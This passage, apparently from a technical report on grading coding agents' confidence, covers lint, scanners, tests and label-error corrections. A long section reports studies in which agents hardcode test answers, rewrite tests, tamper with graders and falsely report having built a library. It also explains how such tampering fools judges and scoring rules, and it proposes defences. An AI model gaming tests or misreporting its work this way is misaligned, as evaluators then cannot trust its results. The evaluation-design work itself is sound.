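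### Lint findings and test results in AI-written code

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran Pylint and two other tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Pylint's counts of errors, warnings and suggested simplifications overlapped strongly between programs that passed the tests and those that failed. Style findings separated the two groups best.

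Programs that passed their tests still had many lint findings. On hard problems, OpenAI's o3 averaged 9.7 findings per passing program and 9.6 across all its programs. Even Pylint's "error" category, which is meant for definite mistakes, was a poor guide to whether a program passed. On medium problems, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.64 such errors per program, both overall and among the programs that passed.

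The relationship also depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of simpler problems, models that passed more tests tended to have fewer findings. Arefin found that Yi-Coder-9B-Chat had the highest average correctness, but Gemma-2-27B-IT had the cleanest lint results.

A compiler error is much stronger evidence of failure. In Arefin's study, 63% of the unsuccessful submissions didn't compile. But the models were small and old, and an agent that can compile its own code should rarely submit a patch that doesn't compile.

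### False alarms and missed weaknesses

Researchers have compared security scanners with human review, security tests and working attacks. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers check 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one weakness. The reviewers labeled 61% of the programs secure and the scanner Semgrep labeled 60% secure, but their labels matched on only 65% of programs. Because the overall rates are so close, an agent's average overconfidence would be almost the same with either set of labels, even though about a third of Semgrep's were wrong by the reviewers' judgment.

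In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Lunghi, Djire and colleagues compared reports from Semgrep and Bandit with three benchmarks' own security checks, counting only programs that worked. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined 433 alarms from Tencent's bug-finding tools. Inspecting one alarm took 10 to 20 minutes.

| Study | Tool | Alarms that were false | Insecure code missed |
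|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 48% | 46% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 33% | 66% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Semgrep and Bandit | 17–25% | 94–96% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Semgrep and Bandit | 39–52% | 6–20% |
| Tang and colleagues | Semgrep | 51% | 53% |
| *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* | Tencent's tools | 76% | Not reported |

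These rates depend on how common real faults are. SecEvalPlus has few false alarms mainly because 62% to 87% of the working programs were insecure, so even random alarms would usually have been right. RiskyPy selects tasks on which scanners raise alarms and uses a language model to judge whether the programs are secure. Tang's study counts any alarm on a repaired file as false, although the file may contain another real fault. Even so, for every tool, the number of alarms distinguished vulnerable from repaired code about as well as chance would, with an AUROC between 0.495 and 0.526.

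Lunghi and colleagues also show that a broken program can get a clean report. In BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks, the server needs a setting that lets it accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule warns against that setting. When the researchers passed the warning to the models, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. The warning disappeared, but the tests could no longer reach the server. In another experiment, after repeated repair, only 1.4% of one model's programs had a Semgrep alarm, while 52% had no alarm and didn't work.

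### Grading confidence against attacks

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (June 2026), Siddiq, Rahman and Santos labeled code by attacking it instead of using a scanner. They gave three models 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular weakness. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures, making 36,000 programs in all. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate request, how confident it was that each program was secure. They labeled a program "secure" only if it passed all its functional tests and no attack succeeded.

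| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 35.6% | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| Labelled secure | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Confidence of 80% or more, but not secure | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| ECE among programs that passed the tests | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The models were overconfident, but the question and the label referred to different events. The models were told to assume that the code passed its functional tests, while the label required the code both to be secure and to pass them. About 39% of GPT-4o-mini's passing programs were secure. A model that always answered 39% would have been well calibrated on the question but would have looked 25 points overconfident when scored against the label. Restricting the data to passing programs reduced ECE by 31% to 39% but discarded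 46% to 86% of the programs.

Siddiq and colleagues call the fifth row "False Trust" and interpret GPT-4o-mini's value as the share of high-confidence programs that were insecure. Their formula divides by all programs, so the actual share must be higher than that value. Since only 14% of the programs were secure, at least 70% of the high-confidence ones were insecure.

One confidence method in the study had an ECE near zero, but its confidence score was the share of a task's 20 programs that had earned the secure label. That score isn't a forecast, because it is calculated from the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

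The study also covered 125 repair tasks in real repositories, where average ECE was about 0.7 for all three models. It counted patches that didn't build as insecure, and these accounted for 45% to 82% of the increase in ECE over the single-file tasks. Among patches that did build, ECE was still 0.50 to 0.52. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables give different averages for the same models (0.46 and 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini on the single-file tasks). The models are also weak by current standards and couldn't run their code before answering.

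### One hundred patches with two labels

In this invented example, a team runs both a linter and the required tests on 100 patches:

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lint findings | 42 | 23 | 65 |
| Lint findings | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two success rates are close, at 65% for lint and 60% for tests, but the labels differ on 41 patches. If the test results are correct, labeling by lint gives a false-pass rate of 23/40 (58%) and a false-fail rate of 18/60 (30%). Lint is still slightly informative, since 65% of the lint-clean patches pass the tests, compared with 51% of the others.

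Suppose the agent forecasts test results with a mean confidence of 60%. It is not overconfident against the test labels, and it looks 5 points underconfident against lint. If the team requires all checks to pass, only 42 patches succeed and the agent looks 18 points overconfident.

### Choosing a signal for each forecast

| Forecast | Suitable signal |
|---|---|
| The code will compile | The compiler's result, with a fixed version and settings |
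| The linter will report nothing new | The linter's findings before and after the patch |
| The required tests will pass | The status of each required test |
| The patch is correct | Tests plus a reviewed sample |
| The code resists known attacks | Attacks on a program that works, with scanner alarms only as leads |
| A maintainer will merge it | The maintainer's decision, which also depends on code quality |

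"All checks green" is a legitimate event to grade against if the team merges only on that condition and asks the agent how likely it is, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of how well the agent predicts whether its code works. Of the 58 patches in the example that fail at least one check, 23 fail only the tests, 18 fail only lint and 17 fail both. Switching off one style rule could make some of the 18 pass and improve the agent's apparent calibration without changing its code or its confidence. Recording each check's result separately lets the evaluator see when this has happened.

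## Handling agents that can edit, skip or write the tests that judge them

An agent that can change the tests that judge it can make itself look better calibrated than it is. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with 90% confidence in each and solves 60. It then makes 30 of its 40 failed solutions pass, for example by rewriting the tests they fail. The grader records 90 passes and scores the agent as perfectly calibrated, although it was overconfident by 30 percentage points.

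This tampering can be modeled as labeling error with a false-pass rate of 75%. Unlike a weak test, which misses a given fault whoever wrote the code, tampering produces false passes at a rate that depends on how the agent behaves, and a few lines in the prompt can change that behavior. An evaluator therefore can't measure the rate on one agent and apply it to another.

Tampering also undermines the scoring rules. If an agent can influence the outcome, the Brier score no longer reliably rewards it for stating the probability it believes. An honest agent that solves 60% of its tasks and always says 60% scores 0.24, where lower is better. The tampering agent above scores 0.09, and an agent that turned every failure into a pass and always said 100% would score a perfect 0. Training an agent on these scores would reward tampering.

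### What counts as tampering

| Behavior | What the agent does | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Altering tests | Changes a test or its expected output to suit faulty code | Restore the test files |
| Skipping tests | Stops a required test from running or counting | Require a result for every listed test |
| Fitting code to visible tests | Writes code that handles the tested inputs without solving the general problem | Hidden tests |
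| Interfering with the grader | Changes the scripts, tools or settings that produce the result | Grade in a fresh environment |

It can be unclear whether a case belongs in the third row. For example, an agent that can't find a fast algorithm may solve small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. This could be an honest best effort, but the program is still wrong, so the correct label is failure whatever the agent intended.

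Copying a published fix leaves the tests alone, so it isn't tampering. It raises the same problem as recalling a fix from training.

### How often agents tamper

Published rates range from under 1% to 92%, largely because some studies use tasks that no honest agent could pass.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) mostly used solvable tasks but made tampering easy. It took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and gave each agent ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the visible test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could edit all four files. For nine "ambiguous" problems, the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

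| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **145 clear problems** | | | |
| Hardcoded answers to test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited the tests or test script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Submitted a partial shortcut | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| **9 ambiguous problems** | | | |
| Hardcoded answers to test cases | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three agents hardcoded answers far more often when the tests were unfair. Overspecified tests can therefore cause false passes as well as false fails. Hardcoding doesn't always produce a wrong label, though. On the clear problems, two of Claude's three hardcoded submissions failed even the visible tests.

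Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the same set-up. They found no significant overall trend in the rate by release date, though it fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that newer models may instead show the behavior on harder tasks than the ones tested.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench problems to contradict the instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 3 where the correct answer is 2. It told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated. With one changed value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

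Stricter prompts reduced cheating, but the effect varied by model and task. On LiveCodeBench problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strictest prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

These figures measure what an agent does when a test is wrong, and some of that behavior is defensible. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the "cheats" corrected a faulty test, which a developer might want even though the instructions forbade it.

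Agents tamper less often on ordinary tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found tampering in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on software and research-engineering tasks. If an agent actually solves 60% of its tasks, tampering in 2.3% of runs turns at most about 6% of its failures into passes and hides at most 2.3 percentage points of overconfidence.

Agents can game tests much more often during training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automated review of a Qwen model's training attempts on repository tasks. The review found that the model changed tests in 3.7% of attempts, interfered with the grading scripts in 8.3% and overfitted to visible tests in 30%. Attempts with these behaviors passed less often than average, perhaps because agents turn to them when a task is going badly. But attempts in which the model retrieved a ready-made solution passed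 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

The same study shows how far a raw pass rate can mislead. A version of the model trained without monitoring passed about 78% of its SWE-bench Verified runs, but 41% of all runs both passed and triggered a monitor for suspicious behavior. Only 36% were clean passes. A version trained with penalties for that behavior passed only 66%, but 65% were clean. Raw labels would have ranked the worse model first. (The monitor mostly looked for access to published fixes, so many of the flagged patches may have worked.)

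| Setting | Built to invite tampering? | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench tasks | Yes, an honest agent can't pass | 76% (GPT-5) |
| Zhong and colleagues, LiveCodeBench problems | Yes, an honest agent can't pass | 2.9% (GPT-5) |
| Gabor and colleagues, ambiguous problems | Yes, editable and unfair tests | 22–44% |
| Gabor and colleagues, clear problems | Partly, editable but fair tests | 0.7–2.1%, without shortcuts |
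| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 | No | 2.3% |
| *The Verification Horizon*, training attempts | No | 3.7% altered tests, 8.3% interfered with the grader |

Some of the evidence on newer models comes from their developers. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively. These rates also come from a setting built to invite cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model's rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent model.

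That card also describes how the problem can return. Some training environments for computer use accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating then appeared in environments outside the training set. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that training reasoning by reinforcement learning substantially raises the rate of such behavior. Every frontier model tested showed the behavior, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Evaluators should therefore measure tampering in the set-up being graded, even for a model with a good record.

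### Passing the visible tests with an unfinished program

Most programs that pass visible tests but fail hidden ones do so without deliberate tampering by the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test used all three in one query.

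Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. This gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only part of the variation. An agent that based its confidence on the visible results would be close to certain that programs were correct even when they failed many of the hidden tests.

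Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", which is a misleading name for much of it. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Usually the agent had built each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

The one exception was an agent that was asked to write a C compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose among the agent's attempts partly caused the false result, because it kept the table for its higher score on the visible tests.

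Giving the agent more tests didn't reliably help. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) describe a subtler failure in *Building to the Test*. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a web table component as a reusable library in a different framework. A suite of 222 browser tests checked the library's behavior through a demo application. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the suite and see the names of the failing tests, but not their code.

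Without the test suite, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With it, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11 runs (two with Claude, five with GPT), the demo contained its own copy of some tested behavior, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. In one GPT run, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 fail in a Claude run whose demo used the library. One agent reported that it had implemented the component library, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line file and written no library.

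Ma and colleagues argue that this isn't cheating, since the tests were fair and the agents didn't change them. That seems right, so the passing label is correct for the claim that the tests will pass but wrong for the claim that the patch does what the task requires. The sample is small, with three runs per model and condition on a single task, but it is still good evidence that hiding a test's code isn't enough if the agent can keep running the test.

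### Comparing detection methods

Gabor and colleagues tried three ways to find tampering. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, to a maximum of ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. They checked whether the test files had changed. They also had language models read each problem and the submitted code.

| Method | What it found | What it missed | Wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
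| Held-out tests | 10 hardcoded or shortcut solutions that had passed the visible tests | 3 shortcuts and 3 hardcoded solutions that passed every test | 4 honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case |
| Edit detection | 1 edit to the test script | All hardcoding | Several deletions of the test script after the tests had passed |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 confirmed cases | 2 cases on a problem with an incorrect test | 3 |

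The first two rows cover all three agents, and the last covers only Codex and Claude Code. People reviewed 27 submissions, mostly ones that some method had flagged, so a case that every method missed would not appear in the table. With only 12 confirmed cases, the judge's error rates are very rough estimates.

An evaluator who reads the table only for correct labels, not to catch tampering, can count the four honest attempts that failed a held-out test as correctly labelled "fail", because they were inadequate. Held-out tests can't identify tampering in runs that fail the visible tests, but those runs already have the right label. Edit detection did badly at labelling, because every submission it flagged was correct. Gemini deleted the script only after passing, apparently to tidy up, and the one solution whose script it edited also passed with the original script.

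Detecting test edits is still useful. On Zhong and colleagues' contradictory SWE-bench tasks, changing tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating cases from Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

Model judges catch less cheating as the code gets larger. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. In one case, an altered Django test required an outdated database setting to override its replacement. The agent wrote code that did this, with the explanation that it preserved backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. In TRACE, a separate set of 517 runs that Zhao and colleagues cite, GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the cheating.

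False positives become a problem when tampering is rare. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's judge missed 16.7% of tampered runs and flagged 4.6% of honest ones. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve tampering, a judge with those error rates would flag about 17 of them and 45 honest runs. Nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, so a person has to confirm each one before it changes a label.

### Preventing tampering from changing the label

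Most edits to tests stop mattering if the agent's copy of the tests never decides the result.

1. **Take only the patch from the agent's workspace.** Apply it to a clean copy of the repository in a fresh environment. This discards any installed packages, cached files or running programs that the agent left behind.
2. **Restore the tests after applying the patch.** Replace the test files, expected outputs and test settings with trusted copies, so that nothing in the patch can overwrite them. Check any new settings files that the patch adds.
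3. **Require a result for every listed test.** Treat skipped and missing tests as the section on exit codes recommends.
4. **Keep some tests fully hidden.** The agent should be able neither to read them nor to run them. They must check only what the task requires, or they will reject correct patches.
5. **Remove ready-made answers.** *The Verification Horizon* describes deleting later commits from the repository's history and switching off the network where a task doesn't need it.
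6. **Read the diff of passing patches.** The diff is the list of changed lines. Restoring tests can't stop code in the patch that responds to one particular test input. Read every patch that a judge flags, and a random sample of the others.
7. **Give the agent a way to report a bad test.** When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help on contradictory SWE-bench tasks, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

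Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Read-only access restored their performance on those tasks and prevented edits to the tests, although agents could still tailor code to particular test inputs. A reasonable compromise is to provide some read-only tests and grade with others. Most original SWE-bench tasks have dozens of regression tests but only one test of the requested change, so evaluators who want to split the tests of that change will usually have to write more.

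Steps 4, 5 and 7 also change the agent's working conditions. If a company's developers let the agent run every test and give it no way to report a bad one, calibration measured with these steps may look better or worse than it would in their daily use. Steps 1 to 3 don't have this drawback because they happen after the agent has finished.

### Changes that have to edit tests

Many legitimate code changes require editing tests. Renaming a function breaks the tests that call it, and a change in intended behavior makes some expected results wrong. A ban on editing tests would be simple to enforce, but it would have rejected every pull request used to build SWE-bench's tasks, because they all edited test files.

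Suppose a project has a test that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and an agent is given a bug report describing the mistake. Any correct fix will make that test fail, so the agent has to change the expected result. In another project, the test is correct, but an agent changes the expected result to match its own faulty function. Both edits change a single value in a test file, so an automatic check for changed files can't tell them apart. A grader can tell them apart by checking the new value against the task's text and the calendar.

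The agent can therefore edit tests freely, as long as its edits don't decide the label. A benchmark built from merged pull requests makes this easy, because the trusted tests already include the developers' updates. If a patch passes those tests, the agent's edits don't affect the result. If it fails them but passes the agent's version, a reviewer should look at the test that changed. If the edit was necessary, the trusted test is wrong or too strict and needs repair before the patch is regraded. Otherwise the patch has failed, and the reviewer should decide whether the edit was tampering or an honest misreading of the task.

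A team grading new work has no reference tests for the changed behavior. A reviewer can first check the agent's test edits against the task's text alone, then grade the code with the approved tests. A reviewer who sees the code first could judge a test's expected value too favorably because it matches the code's output.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Agents also write new tests to check their own work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. In the 3,000 runs with the standard prompt, models that wrote tests more often didn't solve more tasks:

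| | Runs with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

Differences between the models could hide a benefit from writing tests, so the study also changed the prompt for four of them. When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so on another 93% of tasks but still solved 359 of the 500, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. Gemini solved five fewer tasks when asked to write tests. When asked not to write any, Kimi and DeepSeek solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks and processed 49% and 33% less text. None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the interval for Kimi includes a loss of 6.4 percentage points, so the results don't rule out a benefit from writing tests.

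Many of these files were closer to experiments than to tests. In files from the five models that wrote enough of them to compare, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which check a condition automatically. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such print statements and 5 assertions. A wrong printed value doesn't make a test fail, so a file can exit with code zero even when its output shows the fault the agent needed to notice.

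Commands that ran the agents' own tests returned a non-zero exit code about as often on solved tasks (19.8%) as on unsolved ones (21.3%), and the difference wasn't significant. For Claude and Kimi, the rate was slightly higher on solved tasks. These averages include tests run before the patch was finished, when a failure may be the intended result, so they don't measure how well a final pass predicts success.

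Passing its own tests can still give an agent good evidence that its code is correct. If a function returns something other than what the agent's test expects, either the code or the test is wrong, so a pass can reasonably raise the agent's confidence. But because the agent wrote both, the same error can appear in each. For example, an agent that treats every fourth year as a leap year may write a test that wrongly expects 1900 to be one, and its faulty function will pass.

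In Ma and colleagues' study, the agents in the runs without a test suite had this kind of blind spot. They checked their libraries with their own unit tests, yet between 33 and 74 of the 222 browser tests failed. One agent considered testing in a real browser but decided that its unit tests covered the logic.

Agent-written tests are also problematic as labels because the agent decides how hard they are. A cautious agent with demanding tests could get a lower success rate than a careless one with easy tests, and an agent graded on its own tests would have a reason to make them easy. These tests can also be weak or flaky, like any others. Relying on them would leave GPT-5.2 without a label on almost 98% of tasks.

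It is better to treat tests the agent can change or write as part of the agent's evidence. The evaluator can record whether the agent's final tests passed, then compare the agent's confidence with the trusted result separately for runs where they passed and runs where they did not. If the agent averages 95% confidence after passing its own tests but succeeds on only 70% of those runs, it is giving its own tests too much weight.

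### Scoring tampered runs

**Calibration grading should count a confirmed case of tampering as a failure, keep it in the data, and report it separately.** *The Verification Horizon* sets a precedent by counting suspicious passes as unsuccessful in its "clean resolved" rate and listing them in a separate column.

Dropping these runs might seem more cautious, but it would hide most of the problem. This is the result for the agent with 90% confidence, 60 real successes and 30 tampered passes:

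| | Raw labels | Tampered runs dropped | Tampered runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Success rate | 90% | 86% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 4 points | 30 points |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The rule applies only to a change that passes without doing the task. If a patch passes the trusted tests and a reviewer finds that it does the task, it keeps its passing label even if the agent edited or deleted a test. The edit belongs in the separate report, because a team may not want an agent that changes tests. A copied solution needs its own category, since the code may be right even though the agent didn't work it out. The evaluator can give the scores twice, counting those runs once as passes and once as failures.

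The agent should know how it will be graded before it gives its confidence, so the question can state that the grader will restore the original tests and count a pass obtained by changing or bypassing them as a failure. Asking separately how likely the patch is to pass the tests and how likely it is to be correct may also help find tampering. An agent that gives 95% for passing and 20% for correctness may have noticed that a test is easy to pass, or it may have tampered with the tests, and either is a reason to read the patch.

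The separate report should give confirmed cases as a share of all runs and of all passes, the agent's mean confidence in them, and how the evaluator looked for them. It should also give the number of suspected cases that nobody could settle. The evaluator can treat these like the unresolved runs from flaky tests and calculate the scores both ways.

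## Computing calibration scores and correcting them for wrong labels

Wrong labels affect each calibration score differently. They can leave average overconfidence nearly unchanged while hiding much of an agent's ability to tell good patches from bad ones. An evaluator who knows the false-pass rate α and the false-fail rate β can correct the scores with a short formula. But nobody knows these rates exactly, and they vary so much between agents that using rates from a published audit can give impossible results.

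### From the true success rate to the pass rate

Take all the runs in which an agent gave roughly the same confidence, and suppose that a fraction *p* of those patches are correct. The tests pass a share 1 − β of the correct patches and a share α of the wrong ones, so the pass rate *q* is

$$q = (1-\beta)p + \alpha(1-p) = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)p$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction formula:

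$$p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that grade answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for the same purpose. Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 if the labels are always right, and 0 if the tests pass wrong patches as often as correct ones. Applying the formula to separate confidence groups assumes α and β are the same in every group, which is often doubtful.

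The labels overstate the success rate when *p* is below α/(α + β) and understate it when *p* is higher. In an example from Lee and colleagues, α is 30% and β is 10%, so the two errors cancel when *p* is 75%. With such labels, a perfectly calibrated agent would look underconfident on patches it rates below 75% and overconfident on patches it rates higher.

If β is zero, the labels overstate the success rate at every level. The SWE-ABS audit implies an α of 36% if every failing patch was wrong. At that rate, if half the patches in a group are correct, 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of them pass. The table compares two agents that are each right on half of their patches. One always reports 50% confidence, the correct figure, and the other always reports 68%.

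| | Agent gives 50% | Agent gives 68% |
|---|---|---|
| True overconfidence | 0 | 18 points |
| Overconfidence by the labels | −18 points | 0 |
| True Brier score | 0.250 | 0.282 |
| Brier score by the labels | 0.250 | 0.218 |

The honest agent looks underconfident and the overconfident one looks perfect. (If the question was whether the tests would pass, 68% is the right answer and needs no correction.)

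### Why the Brier score rewards predicting the grader

For one run with confidence *c*, true outcome *Y* and label *L*, the squared error (c − L)² equals c² + (1 − 2c)L, because *L* is either 0 or 1. The same holds for *Y*. Grading by the label instead of the truth therefore changes the run's score by (1 − 2c)(L − Y). Among runs with the same confidence, L − Y averages q − p, which is α(1 − p) − βp. The Brier score shifts by

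$$E\left[(1-2c)\left(\alpha(1-p)-\beta p\right)\right]$$

False passes improve the score of an agent that gives more than 50% and worsen the score of one that gives less. False fails do the opposite. At exactly 50%, neither changes the score, because a pass and a failure get the same score. For the agent that gives 68%, the shift is −0.36 × 0.18, or about −0.065, which accounts for the drop from 0.282 to 0.218.

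The Brier score is a proper scoring rule only for the event used to compute it, which here is a pass, so an agent scores best by reporting *q*, not *p*. A developer who trains an agent's confidence on these labels, or picks the agent with the best Brier score, is therefore selecting for good forecasts of the grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Platt scaling on these labels also shifts confidence toward *q*, and would move the honest agent from 50% to 68%. An evaluator who trusts the error rates can recover the original 50% by computing (0.68 − 0.36)/0.64.

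### How far AUROC shrinks

AUROC compares a random passing patch with a random failing one. Let *v* be the share of passes that are correct and *w* the share of failures that are correct. With probability v(1 − w), the pass is correct and the failure is wrong, as the labels suggest. With probability (1 − v)w, it is the other way round. In the remaining pairs both patches are correct or both are wrong, so confidence favors the pass half the time on average. Adding these up gives

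$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{labels}} = 0.5 + (v-w)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a more general version of this relation. If 10% of passes are wrong and 20% of failures are correct, *v* − *w* is 0.7, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71. Two agents with equal ranking ability can get different scores from the same tests, because *v* and *w* depend on how often each agent is right.

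### Correcting a full set of scores

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, and the tests have an α of 20% and a β of 10%, so J is 0.7. These numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Runs | Pass rate | Corrected success rate | Gap by the labels | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 76% | 80% | 14 points | 10 points |
| 70% | 400 | 62% | 60% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 40% | 200 | 41% | 30% | −1 point | 10 points |

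The agent is overconfident by 10 points at every level. The labels exaggerate the problem at the top and hide it at the bottom.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, do the same correction run by run. They replace each label with

$$U = \frac{L-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

In the example, a pass becomes U = 1.14 and a failure becomes U = −0.29. Neither is a possible outcome, but the average of U in each group is the corrected success rate, which ECE can use in place of the pass rate. For the Brier score, the evaluator should average c² + (1 − 2c)U. Averaging (c − U)² would give the wrong answer, because the simplified formula replaces the squared label with the label itself, and the two are equal only for 0 and 1.

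| | By the labels | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 63% | 62% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 10 points |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.212 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The success rate and ECE barely change, so an evaluator who looked only at those would conclude that the labels were fine. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a more extreme case from training. Its models had an ECE of 7.0% and were overconfident by 6.6 points when trained on clean labels. With 10% of the labels wrong at random, ECE was 6.4%, but the model was underconfident by 4.6 points. This was a single run, and the wrong labels affected both the training and the later rescaling of confidence. Reporting the signed gap beside ECE would reveal such a reversal.

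Correction also amplifies noise. Even a perfectly calibrated agent gets a positive ECE in a finite sample, because chance gaps in different groups don't cancel. With a 60% success rate, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.04 with 100 runs per group and about 0.07 with 30. Dividing by a J of 0.7 raises these to 0.06 and 0.10. In a simulation by Hanada and Futami with a true ECE of zero, their corrected estimate was off by 0.013 on average with 8,000 examples.

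A few large groups of predictions are better than many small ones. Nixon and colleagues recommend groups with equal numbers of predictions, because confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale, leaving evenly spaced groups lower down almost empty. In their tests, equal-sized groups also made the ranking of rescaling methods depend less on the number of groups.

### Turning published audits into rates

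Audits usually report the share of passes that are wrong, 1 − v, and sometimes the share of failures that are correct, *w*. With an overall pass rate *q*, these convert to

$$\alpha = \frac{q(1-v)}{q(1-v)+(1-q)(1-w)} \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-q)w}{(1-q)w+qv}$$

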